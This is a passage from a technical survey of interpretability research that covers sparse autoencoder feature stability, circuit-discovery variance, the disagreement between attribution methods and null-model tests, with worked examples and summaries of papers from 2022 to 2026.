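Wu and colleagues are right that an intervention with a reliable effect lets people predict and control the model under that intervention, whichever pathway the intervention uses. The term "illusion" also implies that the true explanation is known, but Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a true explanation. They also show that a different choice of axes makes the misleading direction in the copying network the faithful one.

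But Makelov and colleagues are right that being able to control a model's behavior does not show what the model does in a normal run. Someone who only wants to steer the model can ignore this distinction, but it is essential for explaining why the model gave an answer. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal cannot bypass the swap, and then checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

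### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Sometimes researchers only need to know that two models work in the same way, for example when they want to study a small model in place of a large one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

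Their test makes variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model. Two sets of activations count as close if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error. The test repeats this n times, with one comparison from each model's side, and counts the number s of comparisons in which the variant of the same model is at least as close. The score is

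congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models share a mechanism, each comparison is a coin toss, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. If their mechanisms clearly differ, the variant of the same model always wins, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 transformers from each. Congruity was high between models with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting models, so the score also reflected how similar the programs were.

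The name-task comparison covered GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier manual work had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one throughout the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families, although two of the smaller Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2 models. These results fit the manual work, but models in the same family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar for reasons other than a shared circuit.

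The paper also proves bounds. Write D for the distance between the two interpretations, measured by how far apart their implementations are, and d for the difference between the models' activations. Under several assumptions about how activations relate to circuits,

(d − E) / (1 + L) ≤ D ≤ d + E + 2ω + κ1 + κ2

E allows for differences between the models' outputs and for activations that do not relate linearly to those outputs. L measures how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes slightly, and ω is the error in inferring circuit differences from activations. For each interpretation, κ is the greatest distance between two of its implementations.

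A large difference in activations therefore proves that the interpretations differ. Similar activations prove less, because the upper bound is at least κ1 + κ2 even if d is 0. Vague interpretations have many dissimilar implementations, so their κ is large and the bound is too loose to show much. Sun and Toneva note that κ is largest when researchers allow every possible alignment map, as in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues. Their guarantee therefore also depends on restricting the map. In practice, researchers also need a circuit to know which parts of the network they can alter, and earlier experiments found many circuits for the name task.

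### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models by a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Kind of claim | Example | What it does not establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | A classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. | That the model uses this information to refuse |
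| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. | That this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model gave harmful help, a particular change would have made it refuse. | That the same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for the example in the table, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with changed activations, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to the same starting point and try a different treatment. Showing that a component was necessary for an answer is harder, because the researcher has to decide what else stays fixed, such as whether backup heads may take over when the component is removed.

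Several explanations may fit the evidence even when it is the right kind, and Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Interventions are the right evidence for a claim about what changing the activations does, but in the intervention experiments on random Pythia models, an algorithm that the models had never learned still got a perfect score.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods justified. In a typical example, a paper describes a patching experiment as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues judged a claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the study measures how often the wording could mislead, not how often the findings are wrong.

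## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders unique?

Researchers often have no algorithm in mind to test with distributed alignment search, so they need a method that proposes directions by itself. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. The directions in the dictionary are called features, and researchers label each one by reading the texts on which it is active.

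Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the features the model itself uses. If so, SAEs trained separately on the same model should find the same features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector with N numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). An SAE with K features computes

code: z = σ(W(x − b))

reconstruction: x̂ = Dz + b

error: ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences

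The encoder matrix W turns the activation into a code z, which has one number for how strongly each feature is active. The dictionary D has K columns, each a vector of length 1, and b is a learned offset. K is usually much larger than N, because layers seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many codes can reconstruct an activation exactly unless something limits them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) limit them by requiring sparsity, which is therefore the method's identifying assumption. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. The older ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and adds to the reconstruction error a penalty proportional to the sum of the remaining entries.

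### Two codes for one activation

Sparsity does not always leave a single code. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the offset is zero, and the dictionary has four features:

| Feature | Direction |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |

If two features may be active at once, the activation (7, 7) can be coded exactly as 7 times feature 1 plus 7 times feature 2, or as 5 times feature 3 plus 5 times feature 4, since (4, 3) + (3, 4) = (7, 7). A researcher who had labelled the four features would describe the activation differently depending on the code. The ReLU penalty is lower for the second code, because its entries sum to 10 rather than 14. But choosing the code with the lower penalty is only a tie-breaking rule, like choosing the smallest sum of squares in the regression example.

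If only one feature may be active, the ambiguity disappears. The activation (4, 3) is 5 times feature 3, and no other feature points in that direction. In general, codes with at most k active features are unique if every set of 2k features is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. This spark condition works because the difference between two codes with the same reconstruction has at most 2k nonzero entries and reconstructs to zero. In the example, that difference is (7, 7, −5, −5).

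Two dimensions allow at most two independent features, so the condition can't hold with k = 2. But in 768 dimensions, a dictionary of 4,096 features can satisfy it with k = 40, because any 80 of them can be independent. A dictionary can therefore have many more features than dimensions and still give unique codes.

The dictionary has been fixed so far, but an SAE also has to learn it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem for this case. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset exactly with k active features, they are the same apart from the order and scale of their features. The number of examples guaranteed to be enough is k times the square of the number of possible k-feature sets. For 40 active features out of 4,096, that is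 more than 10^194 examples. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which no SAE trained on a real model achieves.

Other theorems prove uniqueness under different conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does so without assuming a known number of features, by looking for the smallest set that works. It requires non-negative codes to settle each feature's sign. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE can fully recover the true features if they are extremely sparse and do not overlap. Language rarely meets that condition, since a sentence can be French, polite and about tax law at once. These theorems show that unique dictionaries are possible, but not that trained SAEs find them.

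### Training again with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two TopK SAEs, with about 32,000 features each, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both training runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set the initial weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by dictionary direction, to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

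The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier work had reported that more than 90% of features were shared on GPT-2, but it used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

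Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could predict well where the feature would be active. Yet the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A sensible label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same feature.

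Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They compared seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M and found that TopK was among the most consistent, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. Their results may differ from Paulo and Belrose's because Song and colleagues used a different layer, a smaller dictionary and a different measure, and chose each design's settings to maximise agreement. Similarity also ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Anyone searching for a rare but dangerous behaviour would probably be relying on the less consistent features.

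### Features that appear, split and merge

The size of the dictionary also changes which features an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2. They asked whether any size gives units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's error falls, the feature carries information that the SAE lacked. If the error rises, the SAE already represented that information and the insertion duplicates it. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually lowered the error. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 of these relative to the one with 768. One was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.77 higher than the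 larger one's where this feature was active, and 0.48 higher where it was inactive.

Other features split when the SAE is larger. In an example that Leask and colleagues cite, one feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) becomes three, including one for the letters and one for the digits. The two sets of features are compatible, like a map of countries and a map of provinces, but "the feature for base64" has no definite meaning until we specify the dictionary size.

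Merging is a more serious problem. A network might store three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A small SAE can learn these six features and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with one. If blue and square each have strength 1, the sum of the code's entries falls from 2 to about 1.41. Training for sparsity therefore favours merging features that the network stores separately.

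Leask and colleagues looked for merged features in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating the directions as activations. The second SAE split the "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they may not fully capture many of the features. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the features in a large dictionary are indivisible.

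### Unstable features in shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly reply to these results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called features stable if they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%. Roughly half were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, well above the shares that Paulo and Belrose found, though the matching rule was more lenient because it ignored the encoder.

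Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features harmed the reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features because those are active less often. Removing stable features also did much more harm to GPT-2's next-word predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. A typical unstable feature was active on words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. These results are averages, however, and a feature that rarely matters for predicting text could still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it is active.

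With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less well. With a little over 60 active features, a ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance and had 0.3% unstable features, while a TopK SAE explained 89% and had 9.8% unstable features.

The main finding is that the unstable features span much the same subspace in different runs, even though the individual features rarely recur. (A subspace is the set of all combinations of some directions, such as a plane in ordinary space.) The leading directions of that subspace in one run described the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own leading directions did.

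The four-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns features 1 and 2, and another learns features 3 and 4. The two pairs share no direction, but every point in the plane is a combination of either pair, so both runs identify the same plane. The first pair would give a sparser description if many activations lay exactly along feature 1, because the second run would need two features to describe each of them. If most activations mix several directions from the plane, the first pair loses this advantage, and which pair the SAE learns depends on the seed.

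The difference affects experiments on the network. Removing feature 1 from the activation (7, 7) leaves (0, 7), while removing feature 3 leaves (3, 4). Removing the whole plane leaves (0, 0), whichever pair the SAE learned. A researcher can therefore make a reproducible claim about what the plane does, even if claims about single directions in it depend on the seed. Likewise, the data in the regression example determined b1 + 2·b2 but neither coefficient.

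Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 generic features recurred in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This fits the spark condition, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

The evidence is weaker in GPT-2. The subspace of the unstable features has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so it is much larger than a plane and takes up much of the available space. The paper also acknowledges that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable features.

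### The same dictionary with different codes

Studies that compare only dictionaries can miss a second kind of instability. Two SAEs could learn exactly the four features of the example, and one encoder could still describe (7, 7) with features 1 and 2 while the other used features 3 and 4. The definition of identifiability that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) give in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore covers both. Write f and f′ for the encoders of two independently trained SAEs, and D and D′ for their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some Π satisfies

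‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

Here Π is a signed permutation, which can only reorder the features and reverse their directions. The definition is useful only if the tolerances ε_z and ε_D are small.

Their first theorem is that a stable dictionary does not ensure stable codes. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, another encoder reconstructs equally well but uses different features on some inputs. The proof uses two pairs of features in one plane, as in the example above. The constructed dictionary is extreme, since all its features lie in only k dimensions, so the theorem shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

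To exclude such cases, the paper turns to a condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse code z, with δ below 1. In words, the reconstruction must have about the same length as its code, which happens when features that are active together are nearly perpendicular. To guarantee unique codes, the condition must also cover differences between two codes. The four-feature dictionary fails, because the difference (7, 7, −5, −5) has a squared length of 148 and its reconstruction has length 0.

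Nobody can check this condition on a real dictionary, since 4,096 features have more than 10^96 subsets of 40. The approximate version requires it only for features that the SAE actually uses, combining the sets of active features from two inputs at a time. For such a combined set S, the researchers measure

R(S) = average of (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of D_SᵀD_S

where D_S contains only the features in S. R(S) is 0 if the features are exactly perpendicular. It is 1.46 for the four features in the example and would be about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions.

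The second theorem shows that if two SAEs satisfy the approximate condition, use their features in sufficiently varied combinations and have small enough errors, their dictionaries and codes nearly match up to order and sign. The difference shrinks to zero as the errors do. The proof treats each set of active features as a flat patch laid over the data. The condition keeps different patches distinct, and small errors force both SAEs to put their patches in nearly the same places. Two patches that share exactly one feature meet in a line along that feature's direction.

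After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues wrote the main parts of the proofs in a form that a computer can check. In doing so, they found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

The theorem doesn't yet cover SAEs on real language models, because their errors are too large. For activations of length 1 and 40 active features, the stated bound requires a squared error well below 0.001 on every input. The researchers' lowest average error on a language model was 0.148.

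### Three changes to the design

Nelson and colleagues use the theory to change the TopK SAE in three ways:

- The SAE keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones (AbsTopK). Ordinary SAEs often learn a direction and its opposite as two separate features, and this change makes one of them unnecessary.
- Training adds 0.1 times R(S) to the loss, which pushes features that are active together towards being perpendicular. AbsTopK with this penalty is the identifiable SAE, or iSAE.
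- The encoder refines its code over five steps, because a single multiplication by W is often too crude to find the best one. The paper calls the version with all three changes iSAE-ME.

They trained each version several times with different seeds on artificial data and on activations from Pythia-160M, always with 4,096 features and 40 active ones. In the table, "Dictionary" is the average similarity of matched features, and "Codes" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

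| | Artificial data: error | Dictionary | Codes | Pythia: error | Dictionary | Codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The TopK result on Pythia shows why codes need a separate measure from dictionaries. The two SAEs' dictionaries look fairly similar, with a similarity score of 0.81, but on a typical input the SAEs share only about 23 of their 40 active features.

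On the artificial data, where a true dictionary exists and the activations are exactly sparse, the full version is almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia, no version improves on TopK in both error and code overlap. AbsTopK raises the number of shared active features to about 31 of 40 but reconstructs slightly worse. The full version has the lowest error, but its features overlap slightly less than TopK's. However, the numerical distance between its matched codes improves, falling from 0.49 to 0.30. Activations from an image model show the same trade-off between error and overlap.

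Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from training, which may stop at different good solutions. A simpler possibility is that real activations are not sums of 40 directions from any fixed list. If so, better training would not produce a unique dictionary.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

Even a perfectly reproducible SAE could describe a network incorrectly. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, which means that repeated training runs agree with each other, from structural identifiability, which means that they agree with something real, such as the factors that produced the data.

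Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two runs are each within ε of the truth, they are within 2ε of each other. If they differ by more than 2ε, at least one is more than ε from the truth, so poor agreement between runs is a good reason to doubt that a dictionary lists the model's real features.

This argument applies to the dictionary as a whole. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, SAEs with 160 features learned from data with only 80 true ones. Matches to the true features averaged 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77. Each SAE learned the true features well and filled the rest of its dictionary with near-copies that varied from run to run. A dictionary can therefore contain the right features even if its full list of features changes between runs.

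Agreement between SAE training runs doesn't show that they have recovered the network's features, because separate runs can make the same mistake. In the example with colours and shapes, sparsity favours learning the nine combinations in every large SAE. A hundred runs with different seeds might all learn the same "blue square" feature even though the network stores blue and square separately.

A feature can also match a real concept that the network does not use. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports features with clear meanings in models of artificial grammars, but changing those features did not affect the models as intended. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and run interventions to test whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the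 matching behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

Interventions could also help to decide between the six separate features and the nine combined ones. A researcher could apply the same blue-to-red shift to the activations for squares, circles and triangles. If the output changes in the same way for all three shapes, the network handles colour separately from shape, and the dictionary of six describes it better, no matter how often SAEs find the nine.

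## When explanations disagree, is non-identification the cause?

Two explanations of one network can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with identification. The search may have used too few examples, or the two methods may measure different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures, and non-identification is only one of them. The paper supplies the definitions, and most of the signs and remedies below follow from them:

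| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error: the sample is too small or the method too noisy | The explanation changes with the sample, but less as the sample grows | More data, better estimators, corrections for multiple tests |
| Bad fit: no allowed explanation describes the network well | Even the best explanation has a large error, however much data there is | Allow richer explanations, or explain a narrower behaviour |
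| Non-identification: several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different explanations tie for the lowest error, however much data there is | Ask new questions, allow fewer explanations, or report all that tie |
| Mismatch: the method measures something other than what the claim is about | Each method gives a stable answer, but the answers differ or fail to predict what the claim implies | State the estimand and measure that |

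Several of these causes can occur together. When non-identification comes from thin evidence, such as inputs and outputs alone, the paper recommends allowing fewer explanations. When it comes from redundant pathways in the network, like nodes A and B, the paper recommends new interventions.

### Circuits from a noisy sample

Many automatic searches score every connection in a network and keep the highest-scoring ones. A connection's exact score is its average effect under activation patching with a contrasting prompt. Computing this takes a separate run for every connection and prompt, so researchers usually approximate it. A popular approximation, EAP-IG, multiplies the change in the signal by the output's gradient, averaged over several steps between the two prompts.

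Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits depend on the prompts. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters on the name task, the year-completion task and subject–verb agreement. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search again each time. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. These are averages over models and tasks, where overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either:

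| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampled with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8, and 0.56 is far below that. The differences between the rows are harder to interpret. Resampling should produce about as much variation as fresh datasets of the same size, so the datasets may also have differed in size or content. The paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement, which may partly explain its lower error.

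Some of the variation is real. In GPT-2 small, where the team could also compute exact scores, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP, an approximation that takes less compute and uses only one gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Using more prompts reduces this kind of error. Suppose a circuit has room for only one of two connections, whose true average effects are 0.10 and 0.08, and each effect varies independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10. The search picks the weaker connection about 8% of the time with 100 prompts and practically never with 10,000. If both true averages are instead 0.10 and either connection would complete the circuit equally well, the search picks each one half the time, whether it uses 100 prompts or 10,000.

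Repeating a search at several sample sizes is therefore more informative than repeating it at one. But even a perfectly stable result doesn't prove that the explanation is unique, because the software may break ties the same way every time.

Better estimators also help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the signal hardly changes in some of them. Suppose the signal stays at 0 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 3, and rises to 2 in the second, where the gradient is 1. The signal's contribution is 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient, which is 2, by the total change, which is also 2, and gets 4.

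Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in its own step. They compared circuits from samples of 1,000 prompts, using four models and three tasks. The CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, and were about equally faithful. So some of the instability was estimation error.

Some explanations differ even when the data stay the same. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard varied only the settings of the search. For the year-completion task, one setting produced a circuit with 28 connections and another a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet their error rates were almost equal, with answers that differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. We would expect this pattern under non-identification, but it is weak evidence because the error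 rate counts only changed answers and both circuits make many mistakes. The paper says that instability is consistent with non-identification but does not prove it.

### One circuit for many phrasings

On the name task, the same comparison looks more like a bad fit than non-identification. The circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, and every one of them disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so it makes little sense to ask which is the right explanation. This one search may have missed an allowed circuit that fits better, but its poor result is a good reason to try larger circuits first.

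A circuit can also fit badly because the network handles a task in more than one way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts drawn from several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. This is compatible with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because that figure compares circuits averaged over whole datasets.

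If the model uses two mechanisms, a single circuit for the task describes neither well, and adding prompts only makes the average of the two more precise. Each group of templates then needs its own explanation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that this approach can cover a whole task, since people can phrase the same request in endless ways. But low overlap alone does not establish two mechanisms. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words also looked different but were largely interchangeable. The same check would help here, by running the circuit from one group of templates on prompts from the other.

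### Two correct answers to different questions

Mismatch is easiest to see in input attribution. For example, the model f = x1·x2 outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). The baseline, meaning the values that stand for "absent", is (0, 0). Setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so ablation gives each input a score of 1.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead divide the output among the inputs. To compute them, we start from the baseline, add the inputs one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average of its change over all possible orders. Whichever of x1 and x2 comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets 1/2.

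Both answers are correct and unambiguous. Ablation measures how much the output would drop without one input, and these drops need not add up to the output. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Someone who reads "x2 gets 1/2" as "half the output would remain without x2" is misinterpreting a correct result.

The baseline is also part of the estimand. With a baseline of (1, 0), x1 already has its baseline value, so both methods give 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same effect for neural networks, where a relevant input can become irrelevant under another baseline.

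*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements to choices like these. For Shapley values, the most consequential choice is often how to handle absent inputs. One version replaces them with values from other cases, while another averages over cases that match the inputs present. The two agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Suppose a model outputs x1 and never reads x2, but x2 always equals x1. Both are 1 in the case being explained and 0 on average. The replacing version gives x1 all the credit because it describes what the model reads. The matching version describes which inputs carry information about the output, so it gives half the credit to x2, which is enough to predict the output.

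### How often attribution methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of this disagreement. It compares six attribution methods on four datasets, two of tabular data, one of news texts and one of images. On the news texts, for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of each prediction's 11 highest-scoring words had the same rank in both. On images, the scores of two gradient methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, while LIME and a version of SHAP reached 0.90 across larger image regions.

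Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often encountered disagreements between explanations in their work. In 86% of responses to a second study, people either picked a method by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a personal favourite, or did not know what to do.

The pattern of disagreement suggests that mismatch explains a good part of it. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly changed inputs. Gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient between a baseline and the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. But the methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with those in the second.

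Explanations can disagree even when the model is simple enough to read directly. For f = 3·x1 + x2 at the input (1, 10), the gradients are 3 and 1, so x1 ranks first, but gradient times input gives 3 and 10, so x2 ranks first. The rankings differ because the gradient measures how much the output changes per unit of input, while gradient times input measures how much each term contributes to the total.

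Explanations also disagree because of estimation error, since LIME and SHAP rely on sampling, and because of poor fit, since LIME fits a linear model to a nonlinear one. Disagreement for neural networks tended to be similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression.

The scores carry some information even when they disagree. Spieker and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME scores with how much predictions changed when they shifted each input. The average rank correlations were 0.63 and 0.71 for house prices and 0.29 and 0.31 for wine quality, compared with about 0 for random scores. Low scores were less reliable than these correlations suggest, because between 26% and 33% of the inputs with scores near zero still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation.

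### What an attribution leaves open

Mismatch can also turn into non-identification. An attribution may be unique and still leave open the question that its user cares about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- The method is complete: its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
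- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The user wants to know how the output changes when one input moves within some neighbourhood of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously in that neighbourhood, that the baseline includes some values outside it, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the last condition.

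Under these conditions, no rule based only on the attribution can reliably distinguish two possible local behaviours. For any such rule, the sensitivity and specificity (the shares of each behaviour that it is guaranteed to recognise) add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

A model with one input shows why. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the current value be x = 1. Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). The model f(x) = x has a score of 1 and is increasing at x = 1. Another model rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls along the line 3 − 2x. It also has f(1) = 1, so its score is also 1, but it is decreasing at x = 1. The score measures the total change from the baseline, which does not determine the slope at the current value.

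The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete and do reveal the slope in a small enough neighbourhood. It also doesn't apply if the user knows the model is linear. And it is a worst-case result, so attributions could still be informative about the models people actually train.

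Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used attributions to guess whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

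They propose instead to measure the local behaviour directly by running the model on changed inputs. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. This takes a lot of computation but is feasible for a small model. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method doesn't scale to whole images.

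### Testing against random networks

An explanation can also look good when there is nothing to explain. To check for this, researchers run the same method on null models, which lack the mechanism they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons* describes the test as follows:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as accuracy.
2. Build B null models, for example by giving the same architecture random weights.
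3. Apply the method to each null model and record its score.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 null models match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The trained network counts as one of the draws, which adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of models, so p can never be 0. If the trained network were another draw from the null models, p would be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of null models, B, but a small B limits how low p can go. The minimum is 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100.

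The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Each experiment uses 100 random networks:

| Property and network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a film review is positive, in BERT, an early Google language model | All layers do much better than guessing | No layer is significantly better |
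| Parts of speech, in BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places, in Pythia-160M | Strong results even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

Random networks do well because they still pass on information about the words. Each word keeps its own consistent vector, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The sentiment result therefore shows that this probe gives no good evidence that training added anything to what the words already reveal, though BERT may still represent sentiment.

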